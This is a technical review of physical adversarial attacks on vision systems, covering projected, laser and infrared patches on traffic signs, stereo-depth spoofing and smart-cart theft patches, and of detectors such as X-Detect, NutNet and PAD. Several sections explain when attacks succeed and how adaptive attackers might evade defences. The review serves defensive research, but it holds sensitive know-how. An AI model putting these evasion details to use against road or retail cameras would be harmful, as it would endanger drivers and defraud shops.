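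It is doubtful that adversarial training caused the improvement. The researchers had computed the projections for the original networks, not the retrained ones. When they retrained both networks in the ordinary way, without altered images, the same projections had a success rate of 0.0% at all five light levels. Any retraining may therefore have been enough to defeat projections made for the original networks. But changing the network is not a dependable defence, since projections computed on YOLOv3 or Mask R-CNN hid the sign from Google's commercial vision service in every frame tested at 120 lux, at up to six metres. Lovisotto and colleagues say they did not test an attacker who adapts to the retrained classifier.

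A detector that finds only small patches could still limit attacks by pushing attackers from cheap stickers that work all day to projectors that work around dusk. It would help less if other attacks that don't use small patches also work in brighter light.

### A patch that works only while a laser is on

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a printed patch with a laser. The patch does nothing until someone points the laser at a car's camera, adding a coloured stripe to the picture. The patch is still small, as SentiNet assumes, but the attack breaks a different assumption, that a patch is harmful, and therefore detectable, in every picture that contains it.

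SentiNet detected the patch 99.4% of the time with the laser on and 2.5% with it off. PatchCleanser and a third defence, PatchGuard, gave similar results. The patch is harmless with the laser off, so missing it then is not an error in itself, but a road operator who drove past with SentiNet running would get no alarm until an attack had begun. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of images or the false positive rate, and they did not design a patch to evade SentiNet while the laser was on. They also consider these defences too slow for real-time use.

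The main result is an average success rate of 91.9% with the laser 50 metres from the car. The patch itself was between 15 and 1 metres from the car, which was moving at 5 km/h. The rate covers hiding and appearing attacks, each tested on the detector it was made for, and is based on only the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300. Those frames last 1.7 seconds, during which the car moves 2.3 metres. Over the best 150 frames, hiding attacks still averaged 98%, but appearing attacks fell from 83% to 44%.

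In their faster drives, Liu and colleagues counted every usable frame. At 50 km/h the car covered the 14 metres in about a second. The detector missed a real object in 21 of 25 frames and reported a false one in 13 of 25. The frame counts are consistent with a single pass at each speed, so the results are rough. The laser operator aimed by hand, and in a separate test the aiming success rate fell from 98.6% at 5 km/h to 65.3% at 20 km/h.

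All of the driving took place on closed roads, and the researchers did not test how a car's planning and control software would respond. Their closest test of a system-level effect used a small robot programmed to halt at stop signs, which the attacks fooled more than 80% of the time. They suggest, but did not test, changing the order in which the camera reads out its rows so that the stripe breaks up or moves between frames.

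### Infrared light and a detector made for it

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues cast infrared patterns onto traffic signs with equipment costing less than $50. Like SLAP, the attack affects the whole sign. A camera without an infrared filter records the pattern as a change of colour, but people can't see it, so drivers and passers-by who might notice a visible attack would miss this one.

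Zimmer and colleagues argue that PatchCleanser can't help, but they didn't test it. PatchCleanser relies on a mask larger than the attacked area, and here the attack covers the entire sign. Masking part of a speed limit sign can also hide the digits that the classifier needs.

The attack works in far brighter light than SLAP. In a car park at about 1,000 lux, ten patterns for each of the attacker's goals succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases. When a car approached from 30 metres away at 10 or 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames, depending on the goal. In one video of 163 frames, the wrong label stayed the same except for a single flicker, so a check for unstable labels would have found little. Strong daylight still limits the attack. In simulation on one classifier, attacks that made other speed limits read as the lowest one succeeded 96% of the time at 10 lux but only 5% at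 5,000 lux.

The results also depend on the camera having no infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues say that many modern cars lack one, partly because filters impair vision at night. They tested two separate camera modules with openly available models, not a production car.

Their detector uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides a picture into regions, and raises an alarm if a sign contains more regions than a set threshold. The reported F1-score combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and reaches 100% only if both do.

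| | Camera standing still | Camera in a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless images | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Alarm threshold, in shapes | 22 | 9 |
| F1-score | 99% | 85% |
| Attack success rate with the detector | 2% | 25% |

The 99% therefore applies only to a stationary camera. For the moving car, the figures work out to about 16 false alarms on harmless images (3.4%) and about 290 missed attacks. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the decline to distant signs, which are small and hard to divide into regions. If so, the detector is weakest early in the approach, when a warning would leave the most time to react.

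They also chose each threshold using the same images on which they report the results, and the two thresholds are far apart. A car in traffic would need one rule that works both at a standstill and on the move, and that rule would probably be less accurate on new images. The comparison with older defences is also uneven, because the attack's success rate of 62% to 68% against image smoothing and adversarial training was measured on simulated images instead of those from the car.

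Zimmer and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows that the detector counts shapes. Such an attacker would presumably look for a simpler pattern, which might be almost as effective. When the researchers reduced the number of altered squares from 192 to 16 in simulations, the rate at which one classifier misread signs fell only from 94% to 87%. It is unknown whether the simpler patterns would escape the detector.

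### Repeated patterns that change the measured distance

Some cars, drones and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, a larger shift means a nearer object:

$$z = \frac{b f}{d}$$

Here *z* is the distance to the object, *b* the spacing between the two lenses, *f* the focal length in pixels and *d* the shift in pixels.

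Repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous. Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write *C*(*x*, *d*) for the mismatch between a pixel *x* in the left picture and the pixel *d* places away in the right one. The software chooses the shift with the smallest mismatch, but if a pattern repeats every *s* pixels, many shifts fit about equally well:

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns), \quad n \in \mathbb{Z}$$

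Suppose the lenses are 12 cm apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. An object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels also match, which would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

SentiNet cannot begin its analysis here, because the vision system outputs a distance for each pixel and the attack does not need to change any label. A repeated pattern can be small, so it may satisfy the assumption that attacks are local and still escape a detector that tests labels. The pattern may also not be an attack, since fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error.

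The strongest evidence from outside a laboratory is in the University of Florida announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, matching algorithms and AI models. The attack worked with a real vehicle at a controlled test site, but the announcement gives no success rates, distances or light levels.

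Repetition alone does not always work. In one example in *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away and was measured at 7.1 metres. Xing and colleagues had to optimize the arrangement of the pattern, and their patches then misled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense, as well as two research models. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports patterns that transferred to stereo models they were not made for. The attack in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) blends the target into its background in the depth estimate, so that the target does not stand out as an obstacle.

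An error in estimated position can also build up gradually. In a case study in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), fixed camouflage on a car shifted its estimated position by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres as the viewing angle changed, and the vehicle behind braked hard. No single frame showed a sudden jump that a detector could flag.

Raising an alarm at every repeated pattern would cause false alarms at many ordinary fences. Rampazzi's team instead changed how the system calculates distance. For traditional algorithms, the team's software recognizes a repeated pattern and keeps the system from settling on a wrong match. The team also altered the AI models themselves. It tried both changes in simulation and on real equipment. It is not clear from the University of Florida announcement how often the changes work, how they affect distance estimates in ordinary scenes, or whether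 the team tested them against an attacker who knew about them.

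## X-Detect: a detector tested on a smart shopping cart

*X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch detector built for a smart shopping cart and tested with printed patches on real products. Dusk, distance and roadside fences cause much less trouble for the cart's camera than for cameras used on roads. It films one item at a time from close up, and the shop has a list of everything it sells.

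### Why a cart suits a detector

A smart cart has a camera and an object detector that identifies each product as the shopper puts it in. A dishonest shopper could stick a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the cart records a carton of milk. The detector still draws a box around the bottle but gives it the wrong label. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this an altering attack, to distinguish it from attacks that hide a product or make a false one appear.

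The cart has several advantages for a defender. The camera's position is fixed, the product is close enough for its packaging to be legible, and the software only has to choose from a known catalogue. The shopper will still be in the shop for some minutes after an alert, so an employee can check the product.

Some shops could also check the item's weight or radio tag, neither of which a printed pattern can affect. But these sensors are expensive, and Na and colleagues report that Amazon replaced the depth cameras and weight sensors in its unstaffed stores with ordinary cameras in 2023. Shops with fewer other sensors depend more on the vision model.

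Hofman and colleagues set three requirements for their detector. It has to raise an alert in time to prevent the theft, work on patterns it has never seen, and provide an explanation with each alert, because a shop that acts on a false alert may accuse an honest customer of stealing.

### Two second opinions on the same product

An attacker computes a patch for one task and one way of processing the picture, and X-Detect relies on the patch losing its effect if either changes. Unlike SentiNet, which moves a suspicious region to other pictures, X-Detect leaves the patch in place and identifies the product again by two other methods. If the new answer differs from the cart's original one, X-Detect raises an alert.

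The first method, the object extraction detector, uses a segmentation network to cut the main object out of the scene along its outline and erase the background. Hofman and colleagues assume that a patch that changes the name a vision system gives a product leaves the product's outline intact, so the cut-out should still contain the whole product. The detector compares the cut-out with ten reference pictures of each product using SIFT, an older image-matching technique that picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of letters on a label, and counts how many match between two pictures. It then names the product by a vote among the seven closest reference pictures. If a patch covers part of the label on a wine bottle, the rest of the bottle should still match pictures of wine better than pictures of milk.

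The second method, the scene processing detector, makes several altered copies of the scene by blurring, sharpening or darkening it, adding random noise, or slightly changing its style. The cart's own model identifies the product in each copy, and the software adds up each product's probabilities and chooses the product with the highest total. Real wine should remain recognizable in a slightly blurred picture, but the patch may stop working.

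Hofman and colleagues combined the two detectors in two ways. In the voting version, both always run, and the software adds their probabilities before choosing a name. In the two-stage version, scene processing runs first, and object extraction runs only if scene processing raises an alert. This saves time, and object extraction can correct a false alarm.

Each alert comes with pictures. Object extraction shows the product beside its closest reference picture, with lines joining the matching points. Scene processing shows the altered copies, each labelled with the name the model gave it. An employee could see at once that the "milk" matches a picture of wine. Hofman and colleagues don't report testing whether these pictures help shop staff judge alerts better.

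### The cart experiment

The team fitted a shopping cart with two identical webcams and a computer that sent the frames to a server. They photographed 20 supermarket products to make the Superstore dataset, with 1,600 pictures for training the cart's model and 600 for testing it. They computed 17 patches meant to make the model classify expensive products as cheap ones. They recorded 1,700 videos of patched products going into the cart, and as many harmless videos as a control.

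All 17 patches were computed on one Faster R-CNN model. To represent attackers who know less, the team replaced the model running on the cart. In the second scenario the cart ran models of the same design from separate training runs, in the third it ran models that shared only the general algorithm, and in the fourth it ran different algorithms, including YOLOv3. The detection rates leave out videos in which the patch failed to change the product's name. Multiplying the share of attacks that worked by the share that X-Detect missed gives a rough estimate of how many attempts would have got past both the model and the detector:

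| What the attacker knows about the cart's model | Attacks that worked | Caught by voting version | Worked and escaped | Caught by two-stage version | Worked and escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80% | 92% | 6% | 88% | 10% |
| Design, but not the trained values | 74% | 88% | 9% | 78% | 16% |
| General algorithm only | 33% | 85% | 5% | 76% | 8% |
| Nothing | 28% | 85% | 4% | 75% | 7% |

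The voting version of X-Detect reduced the share of successful attacks to between a sixth and a twelfth of what it would have been without it, depending on the scenario. A thief who knew nothing about the model had the lowest chance of success, mainly because the patches transferred poorly. X-Detect was slightly worse at catching the ones that did transfer.

In the third scenario, the two-stage version caught 76% of attacks, more than the 74% caught by scene processing alone. This shouldn't be possible, because the two-stage version can raise an alert only after scene processing has done so. The difference is small, but either the procedure or the count must differ from the description.

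Hofman and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier defences that learn from examples of patches. Ad-YOLO, which treats patches as another kind of object to detect, caught only 10% to 13% of the attacks. SAC, which uses a separate network to find and erase patches, caught 37% to 45% but wrongly flagged 32% to 42% of harmless videos. These comparisons favour X-Detect, but its own developers ran them.

X-Detect took about 0.4 seconds per video on a 2018-generation graphics card, a delay that hardly matters while a shopper is still walking the aisles. Much of the computation comes from running the cart's model on every altered copy as well as the original.

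The overall detection rates also don't show whether a thief who tries repeatedly would be caught. Hofman and colleagues argue that someone stealing many items soon would be. If the voting version missed each attack independently 8% of the time, the chance of getting five items past it would be about three in a million. But the misses may be concentrated in a few patches. If one or two of the 17 patches nearly always escaped detection, that alone could produce an 8% miss rate, and a thief who found such a patch could keep using it. Results for each patch would show how concentrated the misses are.

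### Thieves who know about X-Detect

The researchers designed three adaptive attacks. The first optimized a patch to make the product match reference pictures of the cheap item, the second required the patch to keep working after blurring, noise and the other alterations, and the third combined the two. With X-Detect's real settings, the optimization never produced a patch that fooled both the cart and the detector. After the researchers relaxed the settings, the three attacks produced patches that fooled the cart's model in 99%, 89% and 53% of attempts, respectively.

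X-Detect still caught most of these patches. Object extraction flagged every successful patch aimed at it, and scene processing flagged 90% of those aimed at it. Against the combined attack, the voting version caught 95% and the two-stage version 90%. These rates are slightly higher than those for ordinary patches in the first scenario, so the attackers' extra knowledge did not help them evade detection.

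That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the relaxed attacks were optimized against a milder defence than the one they then faced. The failure with the real settings may also be due to the search method. The number of matching points doesn't change smoothly as a pixel changes colour, so an optimizer that works by tiny adjustments has little to guide it. An attacker might do better by trying many patterns and keeping the best.

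A thief could more simply cover the wine label with a good photograph of a milk carton. The cart's model and the comparison with reference pictures might then both identify the bottle as milk, and X-Detect raises an alert only when they disagree. Hofman and colleagues did not test this trick, which is ordinary label-swapping rather than an adversarial attack. The shop loses the same amount of money either way, and a weight sensor would be a better defence against label-swapping.

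### What zero false alarms can establish

The 0% false positive rate that Hofman and colleagues report applies only to the two combined versions in the first three scenarios. Object extraction alone wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless videos, and scene processing alone flagged 7%. In the fourth scenario, the voting version flagged 4% and the two-stage version 2%, or roughly 68 and 34 videos out of 1,700. This increase can't be due to the attacker's knowledge, since harmless videos contain no patch. The cart was running different models, so a shop would need to measure the false positive rate for the model it uses.

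Even where there were no false alarms, the true rate need not be zero. Suppose each harmless item has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

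This is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for medical studies of more than 30 people in which nobody had a particular side effect. With 1,700 harmless videos, the upper limit is 3/1,700, or about 0.18%. If X-Detect wrongly flagged one item in 570, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test without an error. A shopper buying 20 items could therefore get a false alert on up to one visit in 29. If few shoppers carry patches, most alerts could still be false.

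The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If the harmless videos were spread evenly over the 20 products, each product had 85, and the upper limit on its false alert rate is about 3.5%. One product could therefore set off a false alert about once in 30 times, and this experiment might not reveal it.

Both limits assume that the videos are independent, but they all show the same few products in the same cart. If repeated videos of a product are nearly identical, the number of informative trials is closer to 20 than to 1,700. For 20 trials, the full formula gives an upper limit of 14%. The rule also doesn't account for anything absent from the videos, such as torn packaging, a new label design or a child's toy dropped into the cart.

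The team later tested X-Detect on 1,648 ordinary photographs with a newer YOLO model. The two-stage version wrongly flagged 2.6% of them and the voting version 5.1%, both far above the 0.18% limit. These figures don't contradict the cart result, but they suggest that it is specific to that cart, those products and that model.

### Hiding a product instead of renaming it

Every attack in the cart experiment had to leave a bounding box around the product, so the experiment did not cover attacks that hide the product from the cart's model. A thief might prefer a hiding attack, since the cart would not charge for a product it fails to detect. Object extraction locates the product without the cart's model and might help detect items missing from the bill, but Hofman and colleagues did not test this use.

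Na and colleagues found that hiding a product from the object detector was much easier than altering how the detector labeled it. They set up a shelf with a webcam to imitate an unstaffed shop, stocked it with snacks and model fruit, and held printed patches in view for 150 consecutive frames at a time. Hiding patches worked in 69% of frames with snacks and 78% with fruit, while altering patches worked in about 10% of frames with either. The products themselves were easy to recognize. When the patch was random noise, the detector still named one snack correctly in all but four frames and one fruit in all but two.

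The 10% is hard to compare with the 80% success rate on the cart. Na and colleagues counted frames instead of videos, used a different model, and required each patch to produce one particular wrong name, whereas some patches in the cart experiment could produce the name of any product in a cheap group. Some of Na and colleagues' target products were also much easier to imitate than others, so a thief who could choose the target would do better than the average.

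In digital tests, altering patches computed on Faster R-CNN worked against YOLOv5 only about 1% of the time. They worked more often when the attacker first trained a copy of the shop's model on that model's outputs, reaching 14% with snacks and 26% with fruit for the three easiest targets. If a cart displays the name of each item, an attacker could collect these outputs in an afternoon by putting items in and taking them out.

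### Later work and the step to open settings

No shop appears to have reported using X-Detect, and no independent team appears to have repeated the cart experiment. The most similar commercial product is *cashier fraud monitoring* from Fujitsu, which employed two of X-Detect's developers. It uses one ordinary camera per self-checkout kiosk and notifies staff in real time, and Fujitsu reports many trials with clients. Such a system could easily include an alert about a patch, but the trials are not evidence that patch detection works in a shop.

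Overlapping teams have since used the Superstore pictures to test defenses meant to keep the model's answer correct rather than raise an alert. *KDAT* (Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) trains the object detector itself to resist patches and reports that average precision against printed patches rose by 22 percentage points. *AntiStyler* (Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) instead masks the parts of a picture that change most when software removes a noise-like texture, and runs at 10 to 12 frames a second.

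The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. In the Superstore comparison in *AntiStyler* (2026), every defence, including KDAT, reduced performance on harmless pictures, and only AntiStyler improved it on attacked ones. The comparison did not include X-Detect, so it remains unclear whether an alert or a repair would serve a shop better.

X-Detect would lose most of its advantages in the cart if it were used on a street. Object extraction needs reference pictures of every object it may have to identify, and distant objects show too little detail for many points to match. X-Detect also checks only the main object in a scene, but a junction may contain dozens that matter. Scene processing needs no reference pictures and would be easier to transfer, but on its own it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless videos even in the cart. Warehouses and staffed self-checkouts are more promising places to test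 X-Detect next, because they have a limited set of objects and staff who can check whatever it flags.

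## Patches and defences under changing distance, angle and light

On a street or in a car park, the camera or the patch usually moves, and the light changes through the day. A patch that works from one spot may fail from two steps to the side. Changes in distance, angle and light therefore limit attacks even without a defence, and testers who ignore this can credit a defence with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

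### Where a fixed patch keeps working

*AdvScene* describes a way to map these limits for a particular place. The researchers photograph a clean object from many sides and build a three-dimensional model of the scene from small translucent blobs of colour, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. They compute a patch from a single photograph, the anchor view, fix it to the object's surface in the model, and render the scene from other positions. The conditions in which the patch works form its operational envelope:

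$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here *θ* is one viewing condition, such as a combination of distance, angle and zoom, and *Θ* is the set of all conditions considered. *S*(*θ*) is 1 if the attack succeeds under *θ* and 0 if it fails.

To test the AdvScene model, the researchers stuck printed patches on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They used about 305 photographs per scene. Each patch was meant to make a classifier return one particular wrong label. The table compares the attack success rate per photograph with the rates predicted by AdvScene and by the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image.

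| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
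| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

The pasted patch was most misleading close up and at a steep angle, where it predicted 60% success for an attack that almost never worked. The model's overall figure is within a percentage point of the real one, but it overestimates the attack's success by about 15 points beyond 3 metres, where most street cameras operate. The researchers therefore restricted their main conclusions to shorter distances. They don't explain why printed patches did best at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres. The researchers tested only seven objects, so one or two may account for this result.

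They then rendered 2,457 views of each of 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. The attacks succeeded mostly near the anchor view. Tilting the camera sideways made little difference, but moving it closer, further away or around the object often made the attack fail. In the driving scenes, the range of views where the attack worked was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The range also differed between two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, so a map made for one detector is a poor guide to another.

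Averaging over many viewing conditions while computing the patch, as Athalye and colleagues proposed, was the only common technique that much widened the range of conditions in which the patch worked. Without it, the patch had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Most of the improvement came from varying the geometry, and varying only blur or camera noise added almost nothing. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at long distances and steep angles. An attacker can therefore widen the range only up to a point, which helps any defence that narrows it further.

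### Light and colour

The AdvScene experiments did not vary the lighting, and other work suggests that this is a serious gap. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh of Graz University of Technology put a printed patch into an indoor scene with household objects, including a cup, a potted plant and a tennis racket. The patch was meant to stop the detector YOLOv3 from finding anything in the scene. The researchers then inserted the same patch digitally and tried to simulate each physical change.

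The printed and digital patches responded fairly similarly to changes in angle. Both still worked when tilted up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but stopped working when rotated more than about 20 degrees in their own plane. The digital patch worked at every brightness, but the printed one lost its effect entirely once the image became overexposed. Schack and colleagues had fixed the camera's exposure time to produce overexposure, so a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically would encounter this less often.

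Coloured light caused the largest mismatch between the physical and digital tests. With the printed patch in view under a coloured lamp, the detector's average precision (AP), averaged over the object classes, was 40%. When the researchers instead recoloured the image digitally to match the lamp as closely as possible, AP was 14%, which made the attack look far stronger than it was. The test used a single indoor scene and a patch on ordinary paper, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. But real light interacts with paper and ink in ways that a colour filter doesn't reproduce, and this should cause a gap in other places too.

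*REAP*, an earlier and much larger benchmark by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), gave similar results. It rendered patches onto 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. A simpler test, used for comparison, pasted a standard drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. A patch about 25 cm square made Faster R-CNN miss or misread 73% of signs in the simple test but only 39% in the realistic one. The easiest types of sign to attack also differed between the two tests. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 14 to 23 percentage points, depending on the detector, and had a larger effect than leaving out the angle adjustment.

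Adversarial training cut the rate from 39% to 5%, but only from 82% to 54% against two patches of about 25 by 50 cm each. The signs were real, but nobody printed the patches for these tests, so REAP shows how much realistic rendering matters rather than what happens on a road.

### Isolated successes and unreported failures

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, the 2025 study that criticized the field for presenting isolated successes, also proposes a remedy. In a laboratory with controlled light, the researchers showed patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. They changed only the pattern between runs and used a black screen and random noise as controls. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side, and up to 20 degrees above and below.

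The patches generally weakened with distance, but their effectiveness spiked at some distances. The detector also became less confident about the cut-outs as the camera moved away, even when the screen showed no patch. On real people who turned and moved, the patches failed in most positions. Since a screen gives off its own light, the method can't show how a printed patch would perform in sun or shade.

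The researchers also ran physical tests of their patches on detectors the patches were not designed for, but left out the results because they judged them not good enough to report. Those results would have been the most useful in the study for an operator whose detector is unknown to the attacker. Omitting them makes the published record one-sided, just as publishing isolated successes does.

### One test for eleven defences

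Defences are hard to compare because developers usually choose their own attacks, detectors and settings. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They made 94 patches using 13 attack methods against 11 detectors, then pasted each patch into photographs of people and everyday scenes to produce 94,000 images. The main tests used attacks meant to hide people from detectors.

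Four of the defences show how differently such systems can work:

- LGS, short for local gradients smoothing, looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them. It assumes that a patch has harsher texture than an ordinary scene.
- NAPGuard is an object detector trained on pictures of patches. It finds a patch as another detector would find a car, and the system then removes that area. Its training puts special emphasis on natural-looking patches.
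- NutNet contains a model that has learned to reconstruct clean images. Where the reconstruction is poor, NutNet treats the area as a patch and covers it, so it doesn't need to have seen similar patches before.
- PAD looks for areas that seem foreign to their surroundings, then uses the segmentation model Segment Anything to find their outlines and fills them with black.

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, define foreignness in two ways. One is mutual information, the amount that one area reveals about its neighbour:

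$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

*H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the contents of area *A*, and *H*(*A* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains once area *B* is known. You can infer a lot about a section of wall from the section next to it, but little about a shirt from the patch on it. The other sign PAD uses is image quality. It saves the picture again at several levels of JPEG compression, and an area with a different history from the rest changes by a different amount.

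The table gives the AP for people under attack. The lowest figure is for the worst combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | – |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | About 30 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 seconds |
| LGS | 72% | 30% | 0.83 seconds |

The first three are nearly tied on average, but NutNet's worst result was better than the others', and it was by far the fastest of them. PAD takes 30 seconds, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. The averages also don't show some failures. For example, YOLOv7 was fairly resistant without a defence, with an AP of 65%, and NutNet lowered this slightly to 64%.

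How accurately a defence located patches was a poor measure of how well it stopped attacks. NAPGuard's masks fitted the patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. The defences also located large patches better than small ones, but restored detection of fewer of the people carrying large patches. One likely reason is that covering a large patch also covers much of the person. NAPGuard's accuracy may still be more useful to an operator who only wants an alarm.

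### What changed when the patches were printed

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro. They varied the distance (3, 6 and 9 metres), the light (five levels) and the angle (from -90 to 90 degrees). Eighteen frames per patch are too few to cover every combination, so the test can show the effect of each factor on a defence, but not the effect of a combination such as dim light at 9 metres.

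Attacks weakened with distance. AP under attack rose from about 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences, in line with the Graz result on overexposure. Even at the closest range, AP was about twice the 31% average for undefended detectors on digital images. The patches and scenes differed, but printing probably removed much of the attacks' strength, and a defence can more easily appear effective against a weaker attack.

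The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Part of this gap must be due to the attack being stronger head-on, since a flat patch is hardly visible from the side. The reason does not matter to an attacker, because the defences helped least at the angles where the patch was most dangerous.

LGS and NAPGuard still worked on printed patches, but PAD fell behind many defences that it had beaten on digital images. It removed the patches, but it also mistook people for patches and blacked them out, so the detector still missed those people. Jing and colleagues had reported good results for PAD in both physical and digital scenes, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setting.

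PAD's design suggests two possible reasons, though nobody has tested them. PAD looks for differences in image quality, which may be smaller for a printed patch because it passes through the same lens and compression as the rest of the frame, whereas a pasted patch comes from a different file. PAD also looks for regions that are hard to predict from their surroundings, and a person standing against a wall would meet that criterion. Because PAD fills in whole outlines, a false match covering enough of a person can remove the person entirely.

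### Natural-looking patches

An attacker might prefer a patch that looks like a dog or a cartoon to one that looks like coloured noise. On digital images, most defences hardly improved detection against two methods that produce these natural-looking patches. NutNet raised AP by 38 percentage points against a conspicuous patch but by only 7 and 10 points against the natural-looking ones. SAC, the segmentation defence that also did poorly on the shopping cart, gave no improvement.

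Without any defence, however, the two natural-looking patches did much less damage than three conspicuous ones, leaving AP at 71% to 73% rather than 34% to 44%. With each of the six defences compared, at least one conspicuous patch still left AP lower than either natural-looking patch did. An attacker who only wanted to fool the camera would therefore choose a conspicuous patch. The main reason to choose a natural-looking one would be to avoid attracting human attention.

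Zheng and colleagues argue that defences struggle with natural-looking patches because these patches differ from the examples the defences learned from. Researchers had often attributed the difficulty to natural-looking patches having less of the harsh, fine texture that gives a patch away, but Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail and found little difference. Retraining supports their explanation. When they trained NAPGuard on part of their new collection, its average precision against one method of making natural-looking patches rose from 71% to 86%.

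Retraining helped less predictably with patterns that were not in the collection. Against the invisibility-cloak patterns of Wu and colleagues, AP rose from 4% to 71% with SAC and from 52% to 73% with NAPGuard, but only from 18% to 22% with Ad-YOLO. A broader set of examples is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee protection against new designs.

### Attackers who know the defence, and defences with a guarantee

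Zheng and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, again on digital images. These got past SAC easily. LGS was vulnerable because an attacker can make the patch smooth with little loss of effectiveness. Jedi and Zmask held up better because suppressing the features they detect also made the patch less effective. Jedi detects areas with an unusually high density of information, and Zmask detects excessive activity inside the network.

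PAD was the most robust defence because its segmentation model is so complex that the attacker's optimizer cannot easily find changes that help. As with X-Detect's point matching, this robustness may reflect the optimizer's limits more than the defence's strength.

Certified defences, such as PatchCleanser for classifiers, have proofs that hold even against patches designed to evade them, up to an assumed number and size. ObjectSeeker masks different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one version should contain no part of the patch, and combines the detector's results from these versions. DetectorGuard raises an alarm but does not remove the patch.

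In a digital test with one attack method and one patch per image, both certified defences raised YOLOv3's AP from 32% to about 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet and NAPGuard. The guarantee therefore came with lower average performance. With two patches, their AP barely changed. However, the number of cases ObjectSeeker has to check grows exponentially with the number of patches, and the comparison includes no certified results for three patches.

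Printing should not weaken the proof, which covers any pixels within the permitted area, but an attacker can exceed the size limit by bringing the patch closer to the camera.

### Patterned clothing and spectral decomposition

Clothing printed all over with a pattern poses a different problem, since covering the pattern means covering most of the person. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, blur suspicious areas instead. Their system takes each block of two by two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, and computes three differences:

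$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

The system measures contrast horizontally, vertically and diagonally. It then shrinks the image by half and repeats the calculation, picking up coarser patterns each time. Wherever the combined contrast exceeds a threshold at any scale, the system blurs that part of the image. Ordinary clothing can also trigger the blurring, but a detector can usually still recognize a person in a blurred shirt.

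An attacker could respond with a low-contrast pattern. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues combine the system with a detector adversarially trained on faint changes to the whole image. They prove that faint changes produce low contrast readings, but this doesn't support their conclusion that any pattern with low readings must be faint. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* all have the same value, the three differences are zero however far that value is from the original. Broad areas of uniform colour could therefore change a shirt drastically while producing high readings only at their edges.

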